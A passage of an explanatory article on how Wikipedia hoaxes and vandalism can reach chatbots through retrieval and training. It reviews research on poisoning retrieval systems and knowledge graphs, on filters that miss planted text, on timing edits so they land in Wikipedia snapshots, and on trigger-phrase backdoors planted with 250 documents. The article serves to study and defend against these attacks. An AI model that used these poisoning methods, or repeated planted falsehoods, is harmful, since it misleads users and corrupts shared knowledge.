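A fairer measurement would use the vandalism that happens every day. A program could use the live revert-risk scores for Wikidata to spot suspicious changes to simple facts, such as dates of death, and ask several chatbots about those facts every few minutes. Most vandalism on Wikipedia is gone within ten minutes, according to a Wikimedia Foundation statement reported by tbreak, so a program that asked once an hour would miss most cases.

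The program would also need to ask each question several times, because a chatbot's answers can vary. It should record whether the chatbot searched the web, because some seldom do. A correct answer without a search would show only that the chatbot had not retrieved the vandalised page.

### Planting falsehoods as a test

Stoner briefly apologizes in his post ("I'm sorry, Wikipedia") but doesn't discuss whether he should have made the edit. In his defense, he picked a trivial subject, made a single edit and explained exactly what he had done. His fake champion also drew the attention of many people who would have ignored a laboratory result.

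The case against Stoner seems stronger. A company can hire someone to test its own defences, but nobody at Wikipedia had agreed to this test, and neither had the article's readers. Volunteers had to clean up. Any snapshot made while the paragraph was live still contains it, and Stoner can't remove it. Each successful stunt also gives editors another reason to distrust newcomers, most of whom are honest.

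His choice of subject was also less harmless than he thought if Hardekopf did win the 2025 championship. He believed he was filling a gap, but the chatbots would then have been giving a real player's title to somebody else. An experimenter who picks an obscure subject to limit the damage is likely to know little about it.

Researchers learned little from the stunt. The Jar'Edo Wens hoax had already shown that a short, false text could survive on Wikipedia for years, and without a comparison, Stoner couldn't tell what the Wikipedia paragraph had contributed to the chatbots' answers.

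Germain's approach was more considerate. He asked the real journalists he named for permission and used his own website, where he could change or delete the article at any time. His article still misled chatbot users, but perhaps only those who asked which reporters were good at eating hot dogs. Liu and colleagues also avoided wikis when they measured how quickly AI search services cite new pages. Researchers who need to study a wiki can copy one to a private server, add false statements there and connect a language model to the copy. This is less realistic because they have to guess how a commercial chatbot searches and ranks pages.

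If an experiment needed the live site, the researchers could at least ask experienced administrators first, agree on a time limit of a few hours, avoid the dates when snapshots are made, and remove the text themselves. They would have to arrange this privately, because a public notice would warn the editors whose vigilance they might want to test, and a chatbot that retrieved the notice could identify the claim as false.

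Natural vandalism raises a smaller ethical problem. A researcher who spots a false date of death could leave it in place to see how long chatbots take to repeat it, but this would mislead everyone who read the page in the meantime. It would be better to ask the chatbots once, revert the edit immediately, and then time how long they take to stop repeating the error. The researcher would learn less about how errors spread, but would not prolong one for an experiment.

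## Laboratory experiments on retrieval

In most laboratory experiments on retrieval, researchers choose a set of questions and a wrong answer for each, add material that supports the wrong answers to a private copy of a database, and connect a language model to the altered copy. The attack success rate is usually the share of questions for which the model gives the planted answer.

### Retrieved and believed

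Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, reported the first attack of this kind. They used three collections: 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia for the Natural Questions question set, 5.2 million from Wikipedia for the HotpotQA set, and 8.8 million from the wider web. For each collection they took 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each, and added five false passages per question. A program called a retriever turned the question and all the passages into vectors and gave the model the five passages closest to the question. PaLM 2, a Google model, gave the made-up answer to 97% of the Natural Questions, 99% of the HotpotQA questions and 91% of the web questions.

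A planted passage works only if the retriever selects it and it leads the model to give the planted answer. Zou and colleagues also tested texts that met only one of these conditions. A passage that merely repeated the question was always retrieved, but the model gave the planted answer to only 3% of the Natural Questions. Text optimised purely to influence the model succeeded on 2%, because the retriever never selected it. Ordinary false prose, with nothing added to attract the retriever, succeeded on 69% of the Natural Questions, 100% of the HotpotQA questions and 57% of the web questions. Most of the variation came from retrieval, since the retriever found nearly all the false passages for HotpotQA but fewer than half for the other two sets.

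The headline figure of 97% comes from passages that also contained the target question. Such a passage would look odd in an encyclopedia article, so the 69% for ordinary prose is probably a better guide to what someone could achieve by editing Wikipedia.

The design also gave the model little evidence against the planted answer, because there were five false passages and the retriever returned only five passages in total. When it returned more than five, some had to be genuine, and the success rate fell. The scoring also slightly overstated the success rate, because a program counted any reply that contained the planted answer as a success. For GPT-4's replies to the Natural Questions, the program's success rate was 97%, while people who read the replies put it at 92%.

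### Later tests on text collections

Five passages per question is a lot for one person to add to Wikipedia unnoticed. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question, which is much closer to what a single edit could do, and still reports higher success rates than earlier attacks.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks worked well on the standard sets but significantly less well on the expanded ones, so a high success rate on a standard set may not carry over to another collection. More elaborate systems, including agents and chatbots that hold long conversations, were still vulnerable.

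Researchers still use much the same design with newer models. *GuardRAG* (2026), which proposes a filter for retrieved documents, follows the set-up of *PoisonedRAG* with six models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5. None of the answering models named in these experiments is newer than 2025, so the rates could differ for the models people use now.

### Knowledge graphs that people edit

A system that answers questions from a knowledge graph may have to follow several statements in a row, and one false statement can lead it to a wrong answer. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, give the example of the film *Manchester by the Sea*. To find the country where the film was shot, a system goes from the film to the town of Manchester, then to Massachusetts and the United States. If someone adds a statement that this Manchester is in England, the system may answer "United Kingdom".

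Zhao and colleagues tested such attacks on Freebase, a crowd-edited knowledge graph that has since closed, with 1,628 simpler questions and 3,531 harder ones. For each question, they picked five plausible wrong answers and added at most 20 statements that led to them. The part of the graph around each question averaged about 4,200 statements. To make the attack hard to notice, they deleted nothing and used only items and properties that already existed.

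The researchers attacked four question-answering systems. In RoG, the most vulnerable, a planted answer came first for about 43% of the questions. In the other three, the rate was between 14% and 29%.

The choice of statements mattered much more than their number. On the simpler questions, RoG's F1 score for matching the full list of correct answers fell from 0.70 to 0.38. When the researchers added 20 random false statements instead, it fell only to 0.67. Careless mistakes may therefore do little harm to these systems, even in numbers that would be damaging if they were planned.

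In the same study, a system called SubgraphRAG retrieved planted statements for about 87% of the harder questions but used a planted answer in only about half of those cases. The models seem to reject some statements that conflict with what they learned in training. When asked which language people speak in the country where Michelle Bachelet held office (Chile), RoG answered Italian, German, French and Spanish, in that order. It left out Dutch and Portuguese, which the altered graph also supported.

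Zhao and colleagues concluded that the models best at reasoning over graphs are also the most sensitive to poisoning, but their evidence is mixed. RoG's specialised model lost 46% of its F1 score and GPT-4 lost 39%, but the share of questions where the first answer was correct fell more for GPT-4 (by 47%, compared with 39% for RoG's model). The experiment also made retrieval easier than it would be in practice, because each system searched only the few thousand statements around the question rather than all of Freebase.

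In *LoSA*, Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues (2025) removed statements instead of adding them. They targeted a program that translates a question into a database query and runs it on Wikidata or DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted largely from Wikipedia. Removing a true statement can produce a false answer when the question involves a comparison. If someone deletes the length of a country's longest river, for example, the query may return the second longest. Questions that combined several conditions or depended on family relationships were also vulnerable.

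With up to seven removals per question, the program gave a different, wrong answer to 33.3% of 208 questions on DBpedia and 11.4% on Wikidata. Including cases where it returned nothing raises the rates to about 70% and 60%. An empty answer is less harmful than a wrong one, since the user can see that something is missing.

Pokharel and colleagues think Wikidata held up better because it often records related facts in more than one way, so a query can still find the answer. Wikidata's exact rate is uncertain because it ranged from 5.6% to 11.4% depending on the number of removals, but it was always far below DBpedia's. They left out questions whose answers were dates or numbers, so the experiment did not cover errors like Stan Lee's false date of death.

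Deletions would also be harder to sustain on the live site, because Wikidata's editors revert removals more often than additions.

### Graphs that a model builds from text

Some retrieval systems, the best known being Microsoft's GraphRAG, use a language model to turn a text collection into a knowledge graph. The model reads the collection in pieces, extracts items and the relations between them, groups closely connected items into clusters, and writes a summary of each cluster. When a user asks a question, a "local" search looks for individual items and relations, while a "global" search uses the cluster summaries.

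Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, found that this process partly protects against simple poisoning. When genuine and false passages appear together, the model that builds the graph tends to keep the version that fits the rest. The search also favours well-connected items, and an invented one usually has few connections.

However, a graph also lets an attacker change the answers to several questions with one false relation, such as the bridge engineer's invented father. Liang and colleagues designed an attack around relations that many questions share. Each false relation affected 2 to 3.5 questions on average, so the attack needed less text per question than simple poisoning did.

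In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on three other question sets. Their own attack connects a false claim to true facts already in the collection, so that the claim is not isolated in the graph. In the table of attack success rates, the first three rows are from Liang and colleagues, and the last two are averages from Chen and colleagues.

| Questions or type of search | Simple poisoning, plain retrieval | Simple poisoning, graph | Poisoning designed for graphs |
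|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Computer security | 97.4% | 86.4% | 96.4% |
| Global search | 79.8% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| Local search | 79.8% | 40.1% | 72.2% |

Changing the model that writes the answers made little difference in *KEPo*. Success rates on any one question set differed by at most five percentage points across versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen.

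In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered existing text without adding passages. In one attack, they made it less clear which words referred to the same person or thing. A graph builder might then treat "the engineer" and "the duke's son" as two people and divide his relations between them. Changing 60 words in Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War lowered GraphRAG's accuracy on questions about it from 95% to 50%. An older attack, which replaces words with synonyms, lowered accuracy only to 85%.

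The study used only 20 to 30 questions per document. With 20 questions, correct answers would have dropped from 19 to 10, which is too large a drop to be chance but leaves the true size of the effect uncertain. The researchers put the article's length at 134,072 words, which would mean they changed less than 0.05% of it. They may have counted characters by mistake, since they also give *The Little Prince* 94,496 words, and the English translation has about 17,000. If they made the same mistake with both texts, they changed about 0.25% of the article, which is still very little.

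Their second attack aimed for specific wrong answers and succeeded about 91% of the time. It required as few as 48 changed words in *The Little Prince*, but more than 300 on average for two Wikipedia articles about financial crises. An edit that large to a prominent article would probably attract attention.

Honest rewriting can also damage retrieval. Huang and colleagues had language models revise articles from Wikinews, a news site related to Wikipedia, and then used the revised articles to answer more than 1,800 questions. Accuracy changed little when GPT-4o-mini revised the articles, but clearly fell when Gemini 1.5 did. The newer Gemini 3 lowered it less. In one case, the original article said that France's president had questioned how Ukraine could protect Kharkiv. The revised version mentioned him and the United Kingdom in the same phrase, and the answer to a question about who had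 raised the point was then "the U.K."

### Do graphs help?

These studies disagree partly because they tested different attacks. In every row of the table, text written to attack plain retrieval works less well against a graph. That comparison overstates the graph's advantage, because the attacker has not adapted to the graph. When each system faces the attack designed for it, the graph loses its advantage in Liang and colleagues' geography and medical tests and has almost none in their computer security test. It keeps a small advantage in Chen and colleagues' local search and a large one in their global search.

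The type of search explains much of the remaining difference. Global search uses summaries of large clusters, which have room for only the main points, so a single false claim is likely to be left out. Local search, which Liang and colleagues tested, can retrieve the false item directly. The choice of questions also matters. When Chen and colleagues tried the graph attack from *GraphRAG under Fire* on their own questions, it succeeded only 10.7% of the time with global search and 53.8% with local search.

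Wen and colleagues' result is consistent with the others because a graph can outweigh an isolated false passage only if the genuine text is still there. If someone changes the genuine text, the graph builder has nothing accurate to compare the altered version with. A graph therefore seems to help most when an outsider adds a page to a large collection, and less when someone rewrites the main article on a subject, as Zhemao did for real historical figures.

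### Filtering and cross-checking

A filter removes suspicious documents from the retrieved set before the model reads them. Many published filters look excellent in tests, but Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that the tests were often too easy. They reviewed 21 evaluations of defences. At least eight used planted documents that contained the target question word for word, as in *PoisonedRAG*. Five others used documents with another giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. Twelve of the 21 did not report how many genuine documents the defence removed by mistake.

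Kumar and Sahaym then re-created a filter called RAGuard and tested it on passages from *PoisonedRAG*. It missed 19% of them. When they deleted only the question from each passage, the filter missed 76%, and the retriever still selected 93% of the passages. The filter had mostly been detecting the question, which a fabricated Wikipedia article would not normally contain.

Older filters look for text that a language model rates as improbable, on the assumption that planted text reads unnaturally. One such filter missed every passage from *PoisonedRAG*, with or without the question. Liang and colleagues found that this kind of filter did little better than chance on false text written by GPT-4o. On text written by a smaller Llama model, it had to flag 60% of the genuine passages to catch 80% of the planted ones. The detectors that Wen and colleagues tried on their small edits had F1 scores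 between 0.04 and 0.13.

Cross-checking compares the retrieved documents with one another and discards those that contradict the rest. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, one such method removed 42% of genuine documents. At that rate, a system that retrieved nine genuine documents and one false one would lose almost four of the genuine ones on average. Most questions have no planted documents, so the method would usually discard genuine documents without removing any false ones. Honest wiki articles also often disagree about dates and figures, so contradiction is a poor sign of fabrication.

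Other forms of checking have also had small effects. Liang and colleagues asked a model the same question three times and looked for inconsistent reasoning. This stopped roughly 10% of the attacks in geography and medicine but did not work in computer security. Letting the model use its own background knowledge lowered the attacks' success rate by one to six percentage points. Chen and colleagues tried rewording the question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and scanning for suspicious phrases. None of these lowered their attack's success rate by more than 0.6 points. The last two target commands to the model, so they were unlikely to stop a passage that only makes a false claim.

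### Weighting by provenance

A system could also give less weight to text from doubtful sources. Liang and colleagues propose attaching a trust score to every passage and using the score when the system builds the graph, searches it and writes the answer, but they did not test the idea. Kumar and Sahaym included a trust score in their filter, but they do not count it as evidence of detection, because the source labels in their data revealed which documents were false. None of these experiments provides a usable figure for how much provenance helps.

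This is a serious gap for crowd-edited databases, which have unusually detailed provenance. A system could give more weight to a sentence that has been on Wikipedia for eight years than to one that a day-old account added this morning. That would probably have reduced the influence of the 4hgoat accounts, but it would have been less effective against Zhemao's older ones.

A fair test would give planted text a realistic edit history. Researchers could copy the account age, edit count and page age from real hoaxes and from genuine new articles, then measure how often the attack succeeded and how many genuine articles the system ignored. Without the second measurement, a system that ignored everything from new accounts would appear to work well.

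### From a private copy to the live site

Nearly all these experiments assume that the false material stays in place. Zou and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues all mention editing Wikipedia or Wikidata as a way to carry out their attacks, but they ran their tests on private copies, where nobody patrolled or reverted edits. Zou and colleagues defend the assumption by citing an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles. That estimate comes from Carlini and colleagues' work on snapshots, where an edit only has to last until somebody takes the snapshot, whereas an edit aimed at a system that reads the live site has to last until a user asks the question.

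The laboratory rate is therefore only one part of the calculation:

chance of a false answer = chance that the text is still there × laboratory success rate

Among known hoaxes, 8% were still untagged a day after a volunteer patrolled them. At the 69% success rate for ordinary false prose, someone who asks about a false article at that point has about a 5.5% chance (0.08 × 0.69) of getting a false answer.

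That result could be much too low, because the 8% leaves out hoaxes that nobody has found. If there were as many undiscovered hoaxes as known ones, about 54% of all hoaxes would survive the first day, and the result would rise to 37%. A hoax that has already lasted for years is close to certain to survive, so the full laboratory rate applies.

The 69% is also uncertain because it comes from a test with five false passages per question, and a single article might supply only one or two. Improving one part of the calculation may also worsen the other. Text that repeats a likely question is easier to retrieve but also easier for an editor to notice, so researchers who optimise only the laboratory rate could produce text that editors would remove from Wikipedia within an hour.

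Researchers could measure the effect of Wikipedia hoaxes on a model without editing the live site. Wikipedia's administrators can still see deleted articles, so they could help researchers rebuild the encyclopedia as it stood at many random moments in the past, including the hoaxes then online. A model would then use each version to answer questions about every hoax's subject. Its error rate would reflect both how long the known hoaxes lasted and how convincing they were.

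## Measurements and experiments on training data

A false entry can affect what a model learns only if it is online when somebody copies the database, gets through the developer's filters, and makes a difference among billions of other documents. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but none of the studies followed the same false entry through all three.

### What a snapshot captures

Reverting an edit does not change existing snapshots, so even an edit that lasts ten minutes can stay in one permanently if the page is copied during that time. Carlini and colleagues used the public record of edits to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 to estimate how often this could happen. They identified reverts by phrases that editors often use in their comments, then measured how long each reverted edit had lasted. They made no edits themselves because they considered it unethical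 to vandalise Wikipedia and look for the results in the next snapshot, though that would have been the most direct method. About half of the reverted edits were gone within five minutes, but 32% lasted more than an hour and 10% more than a day. They calculated an average of 2.5 hours, much longer than the few minutes that earlier research had found.

They combined these times with an estimate of how well an outsider could predict when Wikimedia would copy each article, and calculated that about 6.5% of malicious edits would have got into the snapshot. The figure is an estimate of what an attacker could have done in 2022 and does not measure how much of Wikipedia was false.

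A vandal who knows nothing about the snapshots has a far smaller chance of getting an edit into one. If Wikimedia makes one snapshot a month, an edit that lasts 2.5 hours has about a 0.35% chance of being in it (2.5 out of 720 hours). Most ordinary vandalism never gets into a snapshot, but Wikipedia receives so much of it that every snapshot probably contains some.

Some assumptions behind the 6.5% figure make it too high. It doesn't account for Wikipedia's limits on how fast an account can edit, or for the blocks that would soon follow a mass attack. Carlini and colleagues expected these to prevent anyone from reaching 6.5% of the whole encyclopedia. Other assumptions make the figure too low. The calculation allows one attempt per article, though a real operator could try again after each revert, and it uses cautious values wherever the copying time was uncertain. It is also based only on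 reverted edits, so it leaves out fabrications that nobody had noticed.

The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages. The results ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 were higher than the English figure. They attribute the higher figures mainly to the more regular copying of small wikis, not to slower editors. The lowest figures may be too low, because on wikis with few edits, such as the Slovak and Slovenian ones, the method could not determine the copying times precisely and so gave very cautious results.

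Training data in smaller languages also tends to depend more on Wikipedia. Multilingual BERT, for example, was trained only on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

### Random order and a day's wait

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to how Wikimedia makes snapshots. One is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that nobody can predict when a particular article will be copied. A bad edit that stays up for 2.5 hours would then have a 2.5/24 chance of being copied, so about 90% of articles would be protected from such an edit.

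That is probably somewhat optimistic, because the average of 2.5 hours is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. If 10% of reverted edits last at least 24 hours and another 22% last at least one hour, the average must be at least 0.10 × 24 + 0.22 × 1, or 2.6 hours. With an average of five hours, random order would protect 79% of articles.

The 90% figure also holds only if nobody restores the text after a revert, but the 4hgoat accounts did restore reverted text. If an operator uses three more sockpuppets to restore a false statement, and each restoration lasts as long as the original edit, the statement is up for ten hours in total and the protected share falls to 58%.

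The other proposal is to hold each snapshot for a day before publishing it and apply any reverts that trusted editors make in the meantime. Reverts by untrusted accounts would not count, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to remove accurate text. Extending the time for review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot. The delay seems minor, because few developers training a model over several months need an encyclopedia that is less than a day old.

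Neither random ordering nor a waiting period would stop a hoax that lasts for years. Random order only affects the hour at which Wikimedia copies a page, and the Jar'Edo Wens hoax was online continuously for nine years and nine months, so it would have been in about 117 monthly snapshots in a row. A waiting period helps only if somebody notices the problem before the period ends. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could choose quiet articles, languages with few moderators, or changes that look valid to a human reader.

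### What Wikimedia has changed since

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of its snapshot system, but the public records give other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* lists the aims as guaranteeing a level of service and retiring the old process. In January 2026 Wikimedia decided to publish the new files alongside the old ones and to make snapshots once a month instead of twice, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The old system still produces a widely used file of current articles.

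Neither ticket mentions random order or a waiting period. The new system does check its data, but not for false content. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Dumps 2] Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* describes how software compares the copy with the live database and fetches any versions that are missing or don't match. A hoax in the live database should also be in the copy, so it passes this check. The new files also come with checksums, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, which developers can use to confirm that they have downloaded exactly what Wikimedia published. It would reveal later changes to the file, but not false articles that were in it when it was published.

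Now that snapshots are monthly, a short-lived falsehood has half as many chances of getting into one, but a developer who wants a correction may have to wait twice as long for it. The 6.5% estimate describes the old process and could be too high or too low for the new files.

In 2025 Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies data to companies, added scores that flag passages in need of a citation and references that may be unreliable. A developer could leave out the passages with the worst scores. This might have removed Jar'Edo Wens, an article with no sources, but it would also remove many accurate sentences that lack a citation.

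### From the snapshot to the training set

The Signpost suggests that Wikipedia's text may reach models more often through larger collections, such as Common Crawl or the Pile, than through Wikimedia's own files. The English Wikipedia makes up 1.5% of the Pile, and Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a more recent collection, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Developers commonly repeat Wikipedia's text several times during training to give it more weight.

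Graf and colleagues measured how much planted text survives the processing that turns web pages into training data. They studied reader comments on ordinary websites and, like Carlini's team, inserted test passages into stored copies of pages rather than live sites. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. When they replaced a comment with a test passage, the passage survived conversion to plain text 72% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages then passed filters for length, repetition, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13% of all pages. That is twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but it assumes that someone could post on every page that has comments.

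A hoax on Wikipedia would probably be much more likely to survive each stage. Its text is the main content of the page, so the conversion should keep it. Developers often build quality filters that favour text resembling Wikipedia. These filters offer some protection against spam but almost none against somebody like Zhemao, because a successful hoax article resembles Wikipedia very closely.

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments as riskier. The same idea would work for Wikipedia without any action by Wikimedia. A developer could download two monthly snapshots and keep only the sentences that are in both. This would remove nearly all short-lived vandalism, but it would also remove a month's new material.

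### 125 edits about animal welfare

The study closest to a real editing campaign, *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026), concerns accurate edits. It used three methods to estimate what language models learn from edits like those of the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced facts about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. The group has made 125 tracked edits to 115 pages. The edits follow Wikipedia's rules but deliberately make animal welfare more prominent, so a reader who disagreed with the group might call the articles slanted. Gnauck belongs to the group, and the paper discloses its authors' links to animal-welfare organisations.

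The first method, TrackStar, relies on the small adjustments that training makes to a model's parameters in response to each text. It compares the adjustment a document would cause with the one a question would cause, and gives the document a high score if the two are similar. The researchers took 36 sections on animal welfare and 36 on other matters, such as company history, from the same articles. They scored all 72 against 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 other questions about the same companies and people. The animal-welfare sections took 68% of the top five places for the animal-welfare questions and 52% for the other questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

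This result is weaker than it sounds because the 72 sections were compared only with each other, not with the rest of a training set, and a passage about caged hens would be expected to resemble a question about caged hens. TrackStar can also score a document that a model was never trained on, so the 68% doesn't establish that Llama 3.1, the model in this test, had learned anything from the edits.

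MAGIC, the second method, estimates how a model's predictions would differ if a document had been left out of its training. The researchers further trained a small Llama model on 118 passages from the edits and 118 random passages from other Wikipedia articles. They did this five times, with the passages in a different order each time. In every run, the ten passages with the most influence on the animal-welfare questions all came from the edits. For the other questions, between four and six of the top ten came from the edits, about as many as expected by chance.

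They checked MAGIC's estimates by leaving out five groups of passages, and the predicted effects were in the right order in every run. Together, these checks are good evidence that MAGIC worked. But five groups have a 1 in 120 chance of falling into the right order at random, so the paper's probability of below 10⁻²³ for a single run can't be right if it rests on five groups.

The larger problem is that the random passages used for comparison could be about anything. The test therefore shows only that text about animal welfare affects predictions about animal welfare more than unrelated text does. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that other people's writing on animal welfare might have had the same effect.

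Among the edits, passages with specific promises, dates and named critics tended to rank highest in influence, such as one about a restaurant group's commitment to stop using eggs from caged hens. Brief statements of a politician's position had little influence. If the same is true of false text, the dates and quantities that made Zhemao's silver mine convincing to readers would also have made it easier for a model to learn.

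In the third test, the researchers trained one copy of the small model on the edits and another on the random passages. They then measured each copy's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word. On animal-welfare text, perplexity was 8.4 for the copy trained on the edits and 12.4 for the other. The original model's perplexity was 11.9, so training on the edits improved its predictions, lowering perplexity by about 29%.

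The paper is unclear about whether either copy had been trained on the test text. Its abstract describes the text as "held-out", meaning that the researchers kept it out of the training set. But according to the method description, each model predicted the same two sets of text that the researchers used for training. If the method description is correct, much of the improvement could come from memorised wording.

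### From half the data to almost none

Half of the training set in these tests came from the edits, but their share of a real training set would be tiny. The 115 edited pages are among roughly seven million articles on the English Wikipedia. If Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of a developer's documents, as in Dolma 3, the edited pages make up about one document in 90 million. Even if the model trains on each of them nine times, their share is only one in ten million.

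Brazilek and colleagues argue that dilution matters much less than this suggests, and that the effect in the largest models should be only two to five times weaker. They start from a small model trained on about one trillion tokens (words and parts of words). A large model might be trained on 15 trillion, but with nine times as much weight on Wikipedia, so the dilution would be 15/9, or about 1.7 times. This is the wrong starting point, because the effects they measured came from 236 passages, not from a trillion tokens.

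They also point out that news reports and press releases contain the same facts as the edits and so reinforce them. That may be true, but a model would then probably learn many of those facts without the edits. Their conclusion that the 125 edits have already changed how the leading models discuss animal welfare is therefore unproven. They did not question any chatbots, and they leave the gap between predicting text and holding a conversation for future work.

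A better test would be to train two models on the same large collection, but with the earlier versions of the 115 pages for one model and the edited versions for the other. Researchers could then ask both models the same questions. This is no longer very expensive for small models. Graf and colleagues trained one with 1.3 billion parameters in about nine hours on four servers.

### Why 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor

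Even among billions of documents, a few planted ones seem able to affect a model. In the much-quoted *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents could give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the trigger made the models produce gibberish, but they wrote normally without it. The research came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

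The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. One hundred planted documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted documents made up only 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest models' training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The same number may work at every size because larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution.

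Zhemao wrote more than 200 articles, and Woodard's network placed articles about him in well over 250 languages. This does not mean that either could have trained a model to state whatever they wrote as fact, because a false fact differs from a trigger phrase in several ways.

If a trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, the planted documents are the model's only evidence about what should follow it. But a false statement about a real person competes with the true ones. If five pages say a bridge engineer's father was a duke and 500 say he was a schoolteacher, a model that has learned its data well should answer that he was a schoolteacher.

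A backdoor trigger needs to work in only one form, whereas a false fact should appear in the model's answers however the user phrases the question. A model that has only memorised "the engineer was the son of a duke" may not mention the engineer when someone asks about the duke's children. But a false fact can mislead anyone who asks about the subject, while a backdoor does nothing until a prompt includes the trigger.

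The difference is smaller for fabricated entries than for false statements about well-known people. Hardly anything online contradicted Zhemao's articles about the Kashin silver mine, so they would have been almost the only evidence about it in a training set. The backdoor experiment did not test whether 250 such articles would be enough for a model to describe the mine as real.

### Planted opinions and instruction tuning

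Graf and colleagues tested claims that compete with others by planting short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models of five sizes. They then gave the models 20 new questions about each of three pairs of companies and recorded how often a model rated the answer favouring the promoted company as more likely. Models trained on clean data did so a little over half the time.

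The researchers tested each model before and after instruction tuning, the further training on example conversations that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The tuning data contained no planted passages. This table shows how much the planted passages raised the models' preference, in percentage points:

| Parameters | Planted share of training data | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
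|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.1% | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |

All the models had clearly absorbed the preference before tuning, but the larger ones showed almost none of it after tuning. With so few questions, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. This result is encouraging because most people use tuned models. It is hard to tell, however, whether tuning removed the preference or only taught the models to answer more evenly when asked which of two companies is better. A false fact, such as the wrong name for someone's father, might survive tuning better than an opinion because there is no even-handed answer to give. The largest of these models is also very small by current standards.

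Results from the untuned models partly support the finding that the number of planted documents matters more than their percentage. The 65-million-parameter model shifted by 9.5 points when the planted passages were 0.01% of its data, or about 260,000 tokens. The 709-million-parameter model shifted by 11.1 points with a similar amount, about 284,000 tokens, which was only 0.001% of its much larger training set. Other pairs of models match less closely.

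Even the smallest dose is large compared with a single edit. For the largest model, 0.001% was about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 passages of around 50 tokens each. The researchers used only 40 different passages for each pair of companies, so the model was trained on each passage about 250 times. A false sentence on Wikipedia would need many copies on other websites to appear that often.

### Medical falsehoods

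Alber and colleagues put false medical information into the Pile, a training dataset, according to a US government health agency's summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 AI-written articles. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

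TechSpot reports that, at the same planted share of 0.001%, more than 7% of the answers contained incorrect information. A model trained on clean data also makes mistakes, so the 4.8% increase is a better measure of the planted articles' effect. TechSpot also reports that the models gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted. A trained backdoor works almost every time, whereas these false claims made bad answers somewhat more common, as one would expect when thousands of accurate articles cover the same subject.

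The poisoned models did as well as other models on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a paper on clinical stewardship, recommends testing models directly for planted misinformation.

Some accounts overstate what the researchers did. NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of them work, describes the study as injecting misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. But TechSpot quotes the researchers as saying that an attack on the largest Llama 2 model "would require 40,000 articles". That number is an extrapolation from 2,000 articles, multiplied by 20 because Llama 2 was trained on 20 times as many tokens. If the number of articles matters more than their percentage, as it did for backdoors, far fewer might be enough.

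Alber and colleagues also proposed a defence that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph. It could catch about nine-tenths of the harmful content, according to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*. Nobody has to find the planted articles or retrain the model, but the check depends on the graph being accurate and complete. Medicine suits this method because experts maintain databases of drugs and diseases. If a developer checked biographies against Wikidata in the same way, any falsehood that an operator had also added to Wikidata would pass the check. True statements about obscure people might also be flagged because nobody had entered them.

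### Whether a correction reaches later models

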